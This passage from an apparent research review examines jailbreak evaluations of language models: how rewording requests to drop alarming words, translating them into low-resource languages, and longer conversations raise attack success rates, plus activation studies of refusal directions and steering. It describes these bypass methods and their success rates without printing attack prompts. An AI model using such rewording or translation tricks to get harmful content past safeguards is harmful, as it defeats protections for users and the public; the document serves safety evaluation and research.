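The claim that refusals depend largely on alarming words is harder to assess, because the rewriting changed the setting of the requests as well as the words. Either change could have made the models comply.

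### Why the two studies disagree

Differences between the models can't explain the disagreement, because three models appear in both studies. The requests probably don't explain it either, since both studies took them from AdvBench and HarmBench and removed duplicates. In the table, the first two columns of results come from Zhou and colleagues. The last two come from Golchin and Wetter and show how the attack success rate changed after the first rewrite.

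| Model | Lowest refusal rate in any of five forms | Unsafe in at least one of five forms | AdvBench, original to rewrite | HarmBench, original to rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 80.8% | 16.8% | 1.0% to 89.4% | 5.0% to 79.5% |
| GPT-4o | 87.6% | 12.4% | 0.0% to 81.2% | 0.5% to 89.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 20.5% | 0.0% to 95.7% | 0.5% to 83.0% |

The number of attempts doesn't explain it either. The rates in the table come from a single rewrite of each request, while the union rates from Zhou and colleagues count a request as failed if any of its five forms fails. If anything, the extra attempts should have made the five-form results look worse. Extra attempts matter only for the highest figures in Golchin and Wetter, where success rates reached 90% to 100% after two to four further rounds of rewriting. The first rewrite had already produced roughly 85% to 90% of the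 total increase in each test set's average.

#### Differences in judging

The two studies used different judges and different definitions of success. Golchin and Wetter used GPT-5.1 to rate how harmful each response was and how practical its details would be in the real world after reasonable adjustments. Allowing for adjustments could make their test more lenient than one that requires the response itself to contain usable content. GPT-5.1 also wrote the rewrites, so an error in how it interprets a request could affect both the rewrite and the rating.

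Still, judging errors can't account for most of the gap between 87% and 12%. GPT-5.1 agreed with the majority of three human experts on safety for 90 of 100 responses and on practicality for 94. Even if GPT-5.1 had wrongly marked the response unsafe in all ten safety disagreements, correcting those labels would lower a success rate by only about ten points. The experts agreed with each other less often, 82% of the time on safety and 77% on practicality, so individual labels are uncertain, but not enough to explain a gap that large.

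Refusal rates also indicate that the rewordings themselves are the main reason the two studies got different results. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4o refused at least 87.6% of the requests in every form. Even if a more lenient judge had counted every other response as unsafe, the unsafe rate for any one form would have been at most about 12%. Golchin and Wetter found that the same model gave harmful, practical responses to more than 80% of their rewrites. The shorter limit on responses can't explain the gap, because a refusal normally comes at the start.

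#### Did the rewrites keep the intent?

If rewording makes a request harmless, a model should answer it, and counting that answer as a successful attack could inflate the success rate. Zhou and colleagues rated the intent of each variant separately. Golchin and Wetter instead gave their judge a description of the original harm and had it decide whether the response served that harm, so a harmless answer to a harmless rewrite should have counted as a failed attack. If the judge applied this rule properly, rewrites that lost the original intent would have lowered the success rates. But they report no separate figure for how many rewrites kept the intent, and a check by a judge from another developer would make the result more convincing.

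It is harder to say whether a request is still the same once the user has hidden its aim. Broomfield and colleagues count two requests as equivalent only if they are equally harmful as well as alike in meaning. Alarming words can be evidence of what the user intends. The tutor can learn something from "without my teacher finding out" that can't be learned from "for Friday's exam", and a model that takes this into account isn't necessarily relying on a superficial cue.

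Hiding the purpose of a request can make the response acceptable, depending on what the restriction protects. If the tutor must never reveal the answer key, it should withhold the key from every student, even one who doesn't mention cheating. But it may explain to a curious student how the school marks exams, and refuse to explain this to a student who says it is for altering grades. Success rates that combine both kinds of request will overstate how often the model broke a rule. The judge in the Golchin and Wetter study counted a response as a success only if it gave practical, harmful details, so many of the successes probably involved content that the model should have withheld from anyone.

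#### How far the wording moved

The best-supported explanation is that the two studies changed the requests in different ways and to very different degrees. Zhou and colleagues aimed to keep their paraphrases close to the original requests, allowing similarity scores from 0.30 to 0.88, where 1 means identical text. Their software wasn't designed to avoid alarming words, so a paraphrase of a request to steal something would usually still mention stealing. Golchin and Wetter deliberately removed such words.

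Changing the wording more doesn't by itself make models more likely to comply. The indirect questions needed more restructuring than the paraphrases, yet they lowered unsafe compliance for three of the five models and raised it by about a point or less for the other two. Models seem to become more likely to comply when a rewrite removes the signs of harm.

When Xie and colleagues added technical terms to requests, with less change to the rest of the wording, compliance rose by 8 to 19 points. The average increase in the later version of the Golchin and Wetter study was much larger, at 69 to 85 points, which suggests that the change of setting may have contributed a great deal. This comparison is rough, because technical terms can be alarming too and the studies used different models and judges.

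A tester could separate the two causes by preparing four versions of each request, with the alarming words either kept or removed and the setting either original or changed. Each version would get the same number of attempts, and a judge from a different developer would check its intent. If removing the words alone stopped most refusals, the complaint about the test sets would be right. If models kept refusing until the setting changed as well, alarming words would be a smaller part of the problem than Golchin and Wetter claim, and rewriting the test sets in calmer language would not fix them.

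## Translation: what the tests have found

In 2023, two research teams reported that OpenAI's models were much more likely to give harmful content when a request was in a low-resource language. Later papers often treat it as a rule that refusals get weaker as languages get rarer. Tests of newer models support this as a rough average, but some models fail most often in English, and some look safe in a rare language only because they can't follow the request.

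### The 2023 findings

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used Google Translate to put the 520 AdvBench requests into 12 languages, four each with low, medium and high amounts of digital text. They sent the translations to GPT-4, translated the responses back into English and labelled them by hand. A response counted as a bypass if it engaged with the request on topic, even if it wasn't usable. The English originals succeeded about 1% of the time and the low-resource translations 79%.

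The 79% is the share of requests that got through in at least one of the four low-resource languages. The highest rate for a single language was 53%, in Zulu. The table shows eight of the 12 languages and English.

| Language | Bypassed | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
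| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Thai | 10.4% | 86.0% | 3.7% |
| Hindi | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
| Mandarin | 2.7% | 96.0% | 1.4% |
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0% |

By the same rule, the four mid-resource languages together reached 22% and the four high-resource ones 11%. Each group had four attempts per request, so the groups are comparable with one another but not with English, which had only one. Failures in the low-resource languages overlapped surprisingly little. If they had been independent, the combined rate would have been 84%, only five points above the actual 79%.

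GPT-4 refused fewer than 5% of the requests in Hmong, but Hmong still had a much lower bypass rate than Zulu because most of the responses were unclear. In such cases, GPT-4 often produced nonsense, identified the language or translated the request back into English. The lower rate therefore reflects GPT-4's weaker Hmong rather than greater caution. The bypasses that did occur may also overstate the danger, since Souly and colleagues later found that the Scots Gaelic responses were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

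Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built MultiJail, a test set that several later studies use, for *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*. They collected 315 harmful English requests, 300 of them from Anthropic's red-teaming data, and had people translate them into nine languages. They then sent the requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 without any added trick, to represent people who write in their own language. Requests in low-resource languages were about three times as likely to produce harmful content as those in high-resource languages, according to the summary in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026).

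This result compares the likelihood of harmful content in two groups of languages, so a request doesn't count as a success just because it worked in one language in a group. It is also a ratio, so it doesn't show how common harmful content was. A threefold difference could mean rates of 3% and 1%, or 60% and 20%.

Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because the models they tested date from June 2023 and Yong and colleagues told OpenAI about their findings before publishing. But the systematic review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) still cites the 79% figure as part of a consistent body of evidence that safety weakens as languages get rarer.

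### Ten models in 79 languages

The widest recent test, *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026), compared ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Migone measured the conditional bypass rate, which is the share of requests handled safely in English that received unsafe responses when translated. The mean rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%.

Migone is vice president of research and innovation at Welo Data, which sells multilingual training data and evaluation services to AI developers (Welo Data, 2026). The company benefits commercially if developers believe their models are unsafe in other languages. That doesn't make the figures wrong, but it is a good reason for an independent team to repeat the test.

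Welo Data had already published *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), which has a similar title and covers the same numbers of models and languages. It lists David Harper, one of the company's data scientists, as lead author. Both versions probably use the same data. The earlier one describes more than 210,000 responses, or roughly 266 for each model in each language. The prompts came from public test sets, including AdvBench, HarmBench and MultiJail, and covered 14 categories of harm. Commercial software translated the prompts, people checked samples, and an automated grader labelled the responses. The company reports high agreement between the grader and human experts.

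As in the earlier Tamil example, any false alarms by the grader outside English would inflate the conditional bypass rates.

#### Why the ranking changed

Migone calculated the bypass rates in three ways, all conditioned on safe English responses and meant to estimate the same quantity. Nine of the ten models changed rank depending on the method, even though the responses were the same.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. The school compares two tutors on 200 requests for exam answers. Tutor A refuses 180 of them in English but answers 27 of those in Tamil, a conditional bypass rate of 15%. Tutor B refuses only 100 in English and answers 12 of those in Tamil, so its lower rate of 12% makes it look safer.

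Suppose, though, that A also refused all 100 requests that B refused in English, and that only 8 of them got through A in Tamil. On these shared requests, A's rate is 8% and B's is 12%, so A now looks safer. A's original score was worse because it included 80 requests that B had never refused, and 19 of those got through in Tamil.

A buyer therefore shouldn't choose between models on a small difference in conditional bypass rate. The change in the overall unsafe rate can mislead too, because a company that picks the model with the smallest increase outside English could end up with one of the least safe. Welo Data sorted the models into groups, and in the most vulnerable group the unsafe rate rose by 20 to 25 percentage points outside English. In the group with the smallest increase, it rose by less than 6 points, but those models were unsafe in every language, including English.

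### Separating the model, the request and the language

A high attack success rate in Bengali could mean that the model is generally unsafe, that the requests are hard to refuse, that models have difficulty with Bengali, or that something went wrong with particular requests in Bengali. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these causes with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers. Here the models are the students, and a safe response counts as a correct answer.

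The study gives the probability of a safe response as

*P*(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, positive numbers become higher probabilities and negative numbers lower ones. The four main parameters are θ, β, γ and τ, and the other two adjust them.

| Parameter | Meaning | Has a separate value for each |
|---|---|---|
| θ | How safe the model is in general | Model |
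| β | How hard the request is to handle safely in English | Request |
| γ | How much difficulty the language adds to all requests | Language |
| τ | How much further difficulty this request has in this language | Request and language |
| δ | How much safer, or less safe, this model is in this language than in English | Model and language |
| α | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones | Request |

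English is the reference language, so γ, τ and δ are all zero there. In an invented example, the tutor has θ = 2 and a request has β = 0.5 and α = 1, which gives a total of 1.5 and an 82% chance of a safe response in English. If Tamil adds a general difficulty of γ = 0.3, the chance falls to 77%. If this request is also unusually hard in Tamil, with τ = 1.2, the chance falls to 50%. If instead τ = 0 and the tutor is particularly safe in Tamil, with δ = 0.5, the chance is 85%, higher than in English.

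In such a model, γ and τ can account for the same differences. If every Tamil request is a little harder, the cause could be Tamil itself (γ) or 315 separate effects of individual requests in Tamil (τ). To separate the two, the researchers chose 40 requests that behaved much the same in every language as fixed points, and assumed that most values of τ are close to zero. They also refitted the model with each of the other nine languages as the reference. Each fit produced a list of the 100 requests with the highest τ, and any two lists shared about 55 requests on average. That is far more than chance would produce, but the choice of reference still affects which requests look problematic.

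#### Models that fail most in English

Zhang and colleagues tested 61 configurations on MultiJail in its ten languages and collected ten responses to each request, about 1.9 million in all. GPT-5.2 judged the responses. In 22 of the 61 configurations, the model was more vulnerable in English than in the low-resource languages.

| Model family | Attack success rate, all languages | Configurations most vulnerable in English |
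|---|---|---|
| GPT | 4.2–6.6% | None |
| Claude | 2.3–4.4% | 2 of 5 |
| Gemini | 3.5–11.8% | None |
| Grok | 5.3–28.1% | All 16 |
| DeepSeek | 2.9–3.0% | All 4 |

These 22 configurations include repeats of the same models, because all 61 come from 16 base models run at various sampling settings. A model that fails most in English at one temperature will probably do so at another. DeepSeek's rates are also so low that any gap between languages must be small in absolute terms.

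The Grok result is much harder to dismiss. Across its 16 configurations, attacks succeeded 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali, its safest language. With reasoning turned off, the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%. The models' failure to understand requests explains very little of this gap, since correcting for it left the English rate 6 to 9 points above that of every low-resource language. The researchers also read 300 pairs of requests and responses from configurations that did worst in English, and confirmed that the models tended to comply in detail in English and refuse briefly in the low-resource language.

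One possible explanation is that the MultiJail requests are most persuasive in English because people wrote them in English. Zhang and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because they saw the same reversal on XSafety, another test set, whose creators used Google Translate instead of human translators. But a request could lose some force in either kind of translation, so the XSafety result doesn't rule out this explanation.

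Using XSafety also changed which models showed the reversal. The total was again 22, out of 53 configurations, but eight of these were GPT configurations, and there were eight fewer Grok configurations than before. The evidence that the reversal exists is therefore stronger than the evidence about which developers' models show it.

Across the ten repeated responses, models switched between safe and unsafe answers to the same request more often in low-resource languages. A tester who measures this variation only in English will therefore probably underestimate it for the translations and attribute some chance failures to translation.

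Zhang and colleagues tested their method by hiding part of the data and trying to predict it. They used a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of safe and unsafe responses. When they hid a whole language, the full statistical model scored 0.875, while simple averages by language did no better than guessing. When they hid a model family, it scored 0.834, below the 0.863 scored by a table of how often each request had failed in each language. The method predicts results for a new language better than for a new developer's models.

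### Fewer refusals without much more harm

A model that stops refusing may still fail to help. *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) tested four small open models on 100 pairs of harmful requests in English and Somali, with the translations verified by Dahir, a native speaker. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the responses as refused, complied or unclear, and Dahir labelled the 34 it declined to assess. The table also gives the share of responses to 50 harmless Somali requests that stayed on topic.

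| Model | Refused, English → Somali | Complied, English → Somali | Unclear in Somali | On topic, harmless Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 → 7 | 0 → 12 | 81 | 6% |
| Aya 23 8B | 83 → 5 | 17 → 4 | 91 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96 → 25 | 4 → 4 | 71 | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 → 60 | 0 → 10 | 30 | 62% |

Llama's refusals fell by 93 points, but its compliance rose by only 12. Aya complied with fewer requests in Somali than in English. This is partly because, as the replies to harmless requests showed, every model except Gemma could barely hold a conversation in Somali on any subject.

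The increases for Llama and Gemma are unlikely to be due to chance, because neither model had complied with a single English request. But Dahir found that only nine of the 30 Somali responses labelled as compliance were coherent passages mainly in Somali. All nine came from Gemma, which had the best Somali of the four models and also kept the most refusals. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but this result is a reason not to assume that a model will stay harmless in Somali as its Somali improves.

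Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, tested the same Llama model on 75 HarmBench requests in English and five other languages. None of the English requests produced an unsafe response. The translations produced 35 in 375 attempts, or 9.3%:

- 8 of 75 in Swahili
- 8 of 75 in Bengali
- 7 of 75 in Hindi
- 7 of 75 in Yoruba
- 5 of 75 in Tagalog

Gaikwad pools the five languages and reports a *p*-value of 0.0013, but this treats 375 versions of the same 75 requests as independent. McNemar's test for each language is safer. Nothing failed in English, so if eight requests fail in a translation, all eight count as new failures and the *p*-value is 0.008. The results for Swahili, Bengali, Hindi and Yoruba remain significant after Holm's correction, but the result for Tagalog does not.

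The 25 requests that include a passage of background text accounted for 24 of the 35 failures. They failed 19% of the time in translation, compared with 4% for the 50 plain requests.

The labels are the weakest part of this test. A very small guard model, Llama Guard 3 1B, assigned them all, and no native speaker checked them. A false-alarm rate of 9% outside English could produce the whole effect. Gaikwad presents the test as proof that the gap exists rather than a measure of its size, and says anyone can repeat it on a laptop in about two hours.

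Larger commercial models have shown only small effects in similar tests. For *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, researchers translated MultiJail into Afrikaans, Kiswahili (Swahili), isiXhosa and isiZulu and kept the 47 requests with the best machine translations. They sent these as single messages to seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. Only DeepSeek gave harmful responses more than 10% of the time, reaching 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili.

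In that study, language had a significant effect when responses were sorted into harmful, harmless and irrelevant, but not when they were sorted only into harmful and not harmful (*p* = 0.089). However, a test with 47 requests could easily miss a modest effect, and English had the lowest rate of harmful responses for every model. Longer conversations drew far more harmful responses in every language, so for these models, language may matter less than the length of the conversation.

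Not every newer model does well. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* tests models that can use outside tools such as search. Across ten models and seven languages, 2.0% of responses to harmful requests were harmful when the model used no tool, but the rate for Gemma 4 31B in Igbo was 24.5%. When it used no tool, Qwen3.5 27B gave no harmful responses in any language, although it gave some after using one. Among the smaller models, a low harm rate again reflected poor comprehension as well as refusal.

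### Are rarer languages less safe?

When a request arrives as a single message, English is usually safer than the average low-resource language. That was the average result in Dahir's test, Gaikwad's test, the single-message test in African languages and Migone's much larger study. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* found the opposite in longer conversations. With machine-translated messages, the seven models gave harmful responses in 72.7% of the English conversations, compared with 69.4% in Afrikaans, 62.3% in Kiswahili, 49.1% in isiZulu and 45.7% in isiXhosa.

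Even for single messages, the size of the gap is uncertain. TukaBench's attack success rate was only 1.4 points higher in seven African languages than in English, while Welo Data reports increases of up to 25 points.

Several differences between the studies could explain the spread in results. Welo Data's prompts include controversial topics and categories such as medical advice, where reasonable people disagree about what is unsafe. Its 78 languages probably also include many rarer than Swahili or Yoruba, with worse translations and automated labels. None of the studies isolates the effects of these differences.

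The evidence for a steady decline as languages get rarer is weaker. Migone tested no high-resource language except English, so that study can't show what happens between English and lower-resource languages. Zhang and colleagues covered the whole range and calculated the share of requests that were harder in each language than in English, after allowing for the language's general difficulty. The share was 44% in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, but only 17% to 27% in the other seven languages, including Bengali, which is also low-resource.

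The amount of digital text is also a poor guide to results for individual languages. Afrikaans and Kiswahili each make up 0.0095% of Common Crawl, but in the longer conversations the Afrikaans rate was much closer than the Kiswahili rate to the English one. Afrikaans is close to Dutch, so models may benefit from Dutch text as well.

#### Exceptions by model

The effect of translation varies as much among open models as among the commercial ones that Zhang and colleagues tested. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) covers up to 60 languages. Translation raised the attack success rate for the Olmo model from 0% to 13.7% on HarmBench requests, and it weakened two Apertus models in nearly every language. Gemma became less safe on one test set but not on the other. Llama failed most often in English on both test sets, the opposite of what Gaikwad found for Llama 3.1 8B. Even within one model family,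 the direction of the effect can depend on the requests, the judge or the model version.

Models also differ on languages with plenty of digital text. Zhou and colleagues found that translation into Chinese significantly raised unsafe compliance in one of five models and lowered it in another. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) tests requests that are only partly in another language. When a different part was translated, refusal rates changed by 0.5 to 13.7 points in Spanish, depending on the model, and by −0.5 to 5.3 points in Chinese. These figures measure refusal, not how much usable harmful content the models gave.

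Translation results may not carry over to other ways of changing the language. *Minionese*, a test set with 18 languages in four resource tiers, also covers code-switching (mixing languages) and transliteration (writing a language in a different script). Each kind of change produced a different pattern of failures.

#### Exceptions by language family and harm type

Welo Data reports that the odds of an unsafe response were 60% to 90% higher in Nilo-Saharan and Niger-Congo languages than in low-resource Indo-European ones. The relative difference in rates is smaller. For example, if 30% of responses were unsafe in the Indo-European languages, about 41% to 45% would be unsafe in the others. Word order, the only grammatical feature the company tested, had no meaningful effect.

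Migone's later analysis found that the ranking of language families that models share is confounded with degenerate translation, so a family may appear dangerous partly because software translates badly into its languages. Differences between models in how the families ranked remained after all of Migone's controls.

Gaikwad's small test shows no such pattern. Llama gave unsafe responses to 8 requests in Swahili and 7 in Yoruba, which are Niger-Congo languages, and to 8 in Bengali and 7 in Hindi, which are Indo-European. The test was too small to rule out a real difference, and Hindi and Bengali have more digital text than most of the languages in the Welo Data study.

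Findings about types of harm conflict even more. Yong and colleagues found that misinformation was among the three topics where attacks succeeded most often, but in Dahir's Somali test, refusals dropped least for misinformation. Welo Data found that unsafe responses on hate and discrimination rose from below 10% in English to 40–50% in several low-resource languages, but Zhang and colleagues found relatively little extra difficulty for discrimination and much more for theft, property crime and weapons.

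Some of this conflict arises because the studies measured different things. Zhang and colleagues removed the general effect of the language before comparing harm types, while Welo Data reported the whole increase. Dahir counted refusals and had only 10 to 20 requests per category. For now, developers have no good grounds for assuming that translation results for one type of harm will hold for the others.

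#### Poor translation

Bad translations turn up even in carefully made test sets. Native speakers who reviewed 945 MultiJail translations for Zhang and colleagues rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66. In one translation, a request to "hot-wire" a car became a request to warm it. The reviewers also looked at 30 perfect translations that produced extreme results and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to an American institution.

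Errors can also make a model look safer. In the longer conversations, the low rates of harmful responses for isiXhosa and isiZulu came with more gibberish. Harmful responses became more common when native speakers, who could also adapt to each reply, took over.

The limit on response length can have a similar effect. Al Sahili and colleagues point out that many non-English scripts need more tokens for the same content, so their 768-token limit cut off more responses in languages other than English and may have lowered the harmfulness scores for those languages. A tester can avoid this by setting the limit high enough for the language that needs the most tokens.

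Having native speakers write the requests avoids translation, but the requests then lack the exact English counterparts that a paired test needs. tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* describes a July 2026 collection drawn from more than 42,000 submissions in Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and five other African languages. Its organisers released the tests without results for any model.

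## Why a refusal can fail in another language

When a model gives restricted content in Tamil that it withholds in English, one of three things may have gone wrong. In a comprehension failure, the model doesn't understand the Tamil request. In a recognition failure, it understands the request but doesn't recognize it as harmful. In an action failure, it recognizes the harm but doesn't refuse.

### Telling the failures apart

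| Failure | Harmless requests in the same language | Harmful requests | Internal signal of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Poor or irrelevant responses | Often garbled or irrelevant responses | Usually weak or absent |
| Recognition | Good responses | Usable harmful content | Weak or absent |
| Action | Good responses | Usable harmful content | Present |

Harmless requests help expose comprehension failures. Gaikwad found an apparent safety gap when Llama 3.1 8B reproduced song lyrics in English but not in Yoruba. The model can't write fluent Yoruba lyrics, so the gap was in ability, not safety.

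Response rates can't separate recognition failures from action failures, because both end in the same response. If the tutor hands over Friday's answer key in fluent Tamil, the school can't tell whether the tutor missed the problem or ignored it. The school could ask the tutor, in a new conversation, whether the student's message requests restricted material. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Ajayi and colleagues in which models sometimes recognised harmful content in African languages but did not consistently refuse to produce it. That pattern points to action failures. But a direct question about harm may lead the model to use knowledge that it doesn't use when answering the original request, so researchers also look inside the model.

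### Reading a model's activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can record these numbers as the model processes a request.

No single number stands for harm, so researchers look for a pattern across the whole list. They average the activations for many harmful requests, do the same for many harmless ones and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction, meaning a set of changes that tends to accompany harmful requests. If *μ*<sub>H</sub> and *μ*<sub>N</sub> are the harmful and harmless averages, the direction *v* and the score *s* of a request with activations *h* are

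*v* = (*μ*<sub>H</sub> − *μ*<sub>N</sub>) / ‖*μ*<sub>H</sub> − *μ*<sub>N</sub>‖  and  *s* = *h* · *v*

A higher score means the activations look more like those for harmful requests. Researchers call *v* a refusal direction if changing the activations along it changes how often the model refuses. That intervention tests for a causal effect, whereas the score shows only a correlation.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* that a direction computed from English affected refusals in all 14 languages they tested. The directions for different languages were also roughly parallel. They concluded that languages largely share one refusal mechanism, and that refusals fail outside English because the models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly in other languages. If they are right, the models fail to recognize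 that a request is harmful, possibly because they understand the language poorly.

Action failures are also possible in principle. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) computed one direction at the end of the user's message and another at the end of the whole input, which includes the fixed markers that close the user's turn. They gave three small open models harmless requests, each followed by a question about whether the request could cause harm. Strengthening the first direction tended to change the answer from no to yes, while strengthening the second left it at no, even though it made the models refuse ordinary requests. These models therefore seem to represent harm and refusal partly separately.

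Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the tutor refuses any request scoring above 6. In English, requests for the answer key score between 8 and 12, and harmless questions between 0 and 4. In Tamil, requests for the key score between 3 and 5, and harmless questions between −3 and −1. A researcher could still tell the two kinds of Tamil request apart perfectly from their scores, but the tutor would refuse none of them, which is an action failure. If both kinds scored between 0 and 4 in Tamil, the tutor would either have a recognition failure or not understand Tamil at all.

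### Four studies from 2026

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) conclude that models represent harmful ideas in low-resource languages but fail to act on them by refusing. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) suspect the same in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, but they find that very little of the English refusal signal survives in other languages. Their test set, LoDNA, contains literal and culturally adapted requests in four African languages.

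Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, finds that whether the refusal direction carries over depends on the language. According to *Minionese*, refusals fail in moderately low-resource languages mainly because the harm signal is too weak to trigger them, and in the rarest languages because the signal itself is lost.

| Study | Models | Languages | Main internal measure | Causal test |
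|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aziz and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B | 23, including 6 low-resource | Whether harmful requests score higher than harmless ones | Yes |
| Oppong and colleagues | Mistral, Llama, Qwen2.5, AfriqueQwen (7–8 billion parameters) | Twi, Hausa, Amharic, Swahili | How much of the English refusal signal remains | No |
| Ivanova | Qwen2.5-14B | Belarusian, Bashkir, Tajik | Whether refusal directions work across languages | Yes |
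| *Minionese* | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Aya Expanse 8B | 18 | Whether a classifier can separate matched requests by their activations | No |

All these models are open and fairly small. The results may not hold for large commercial models, whose activations outsiders can't read.

### Whether the models represent the harm

Aziz and colleagues used Google Translate to prepare 572 harmful and 500 harmless test requests in each language. The three models refused 87.9% of the harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. The researchers then computed a direction from ten high-resource languages and applied it unchanged to the others.

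They measured how often a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. This measure, called AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. It was above 0.85 in most languages and well above 0.5 in all of them, including some where the model refused fewer than a quarter of the harmful requests. Many of these failures therefore can't be due to a complete lack of information about harm.

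The high AUC scores may partly reflect differences in topic or style, though, because the harmful requests came from AdvBench and two similar collections, while the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The scores therefore don't prove that the model detected the harm.

*Minionese* reduces this problem by pairing each of 385 AdvBench requests with a harmless one of similar length and structure. In the tutor test, "Give me the answer key for Friday's exam" might be paired with "Give me the room number for Friday's exam". Classifiers trained on the activations distinguished the harmful requests from the harmless ones with an AUC of at least 0.85 in all but the lowest of the study's four resource groups. In that group, AUC fell, approaching chance in the later layers for Yoruba and Zulu.

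Yoruba also appears in the Aziz study, where AUC was well above chance. The matched pairs may explain the disagreement, since a model with weak Yoruba could detect a general difference in topic but miss the few words that make a request harmful.

Ivanova used the silhouette score to measure how cleanly the activations for harmful and harmless requests separated into clusters. A score near 1 means tight, well-separated clusters, and a score near 0 means overlapping ones. The score was 0.356 for English, 0.169 for Belarusian, 0.085 for Yoruba, 0.065 for Tajik and 0.046 for Bashkir. These low scores don't necessarily contradict the high AUCs, because activations can overlap along most directions and still differ along one.

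### Whether the signal leads to a refusal

Aziz and colleagues found that harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages, as in the invented Tamil example. When they strengthened the signal, the models refused more often, and lower-resource languages needed a larger boost. This is causal evidence that the refusal mechanism can work in these languages if the signal is strong enough.

Strengthening the signal for every request would also make a model refuse harmless ones. The researchers therefore trained a classifier on the activations to decide which requests should get the stronger signal, and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language. The average refusal rate rose from 43.9% to 67.2% for harmful requests, but only from 9.9% to 12.7% for harmless ones. This shows that the models' activations contained enough information to guide many refusals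 that the models didn't make unaided.

The harmful requests that still got through did so for different reasons in different models. For Gemma, the classifier had mistaken 93.7% of them for harmless. For Qwen, it had correctly identified 67.8% as harmful, but the model didn't refuse them even with a stronger signal. Llama's remaining failures were split almost evenly between these two causes. Qwen's failure to refuse requests identified as harmful was especially clear in Amharic, where the classifier caught 83.6% of the harmful requests but 52.1% of all harmful requests got through even with the stronger signal.

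In some of these cases, the models may not have understood the request. The judge counted garbled and irrelevant responses as failures to refuse. The models scored 23.0% to 34.5% on a multiple-choice knowledge test in Swahili, Amharic, Sinhala and Yoruba, where guessing would give about 25%. The scoring method could have lowered these results, but they give little reason to assume that the models understood the harmful requests. The study supports its narrower claim, that the information is often present, better than it supports the claim in its title.

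When Ivanova also strengthened the English refusal signal, the share of harmful requests the model didn't refuse fell from 24.7% to about 1% in Belarusian, from 87.9% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92.0% to 43% in Tajik. So a signal derived from English can produce refusals in all three languages, though less reliably in Bashkir and Tajik. This doesn't show that the model had detected the harm, because Ivanova added the signal to every request and measured its effect only on harmful ones.

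Directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik had little or no reliable effect on refusals, even in those languages. Wang and colleagues had tested three non-English directions, all from languages in which the models refused reliably. The refusal direction may therefore be universal only among languages in which models already refuse reasonably well.

#### How much of the English signal remains

Oppong and colleagues measured the average difference between harmful and safe requests in each African language, then calculated how much of the English difference it reproduced. If *r*<sub>E</sub> is the English difference and *r*<sub>L</sub> the difference in another language, the retained share is

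(*r*<sub>E</sub> · *r*<sub>L</sub>) / (*r*<sub>E</sub> · *r*<sub>E</sub>) × 100%

The retained share depends on the size and direction of the difference. If the Tamil difference were half as large as the English one and pointed 60 degrees away from it, the retained share would be 25%.

The main results cover three models in four languages. For literal translations, the retained share was below 10% in 11 of the 12 model-language combinations and negative in six. The exception was Llama in Swahili, at 27.3%. Cultural adaptation made little difference to this pattern.

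These figures can't show which of the three failures is the cause, since any of them could leave a weak English signal. The researchers take the strong similarity between literal and adapted requests as a sign that the models encoded the concepts. But they measured both kinds from the same average of safe requests, which makes the two differences look alike even if the models encoded little of either request's meaning.

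Native speakers who read the responses found repetition, copied prompts, unexpected changes of language and corrupted Amharic script, which suggest comprehension problems. In one case, Mistral complied with a harmful request in coherent Swahili. It probably understood the request, but the response doesn't show whether it failed to recognize the harm or recognized it and failed to refuse. The researchers describe their evidence as correlational and warn that the way models split Amharic into tokens may have distorted the measurements.

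### Whether the findings can be reconciled

Much of the conflict between Aziz and Oppong comes from treating separation and size as the same thing. AUC measures how often harmful requests score higher than harmless ones, by any margin, while the retained share measures the size of that margin. A small but consistent difference would give a high AUC and a low retained share.

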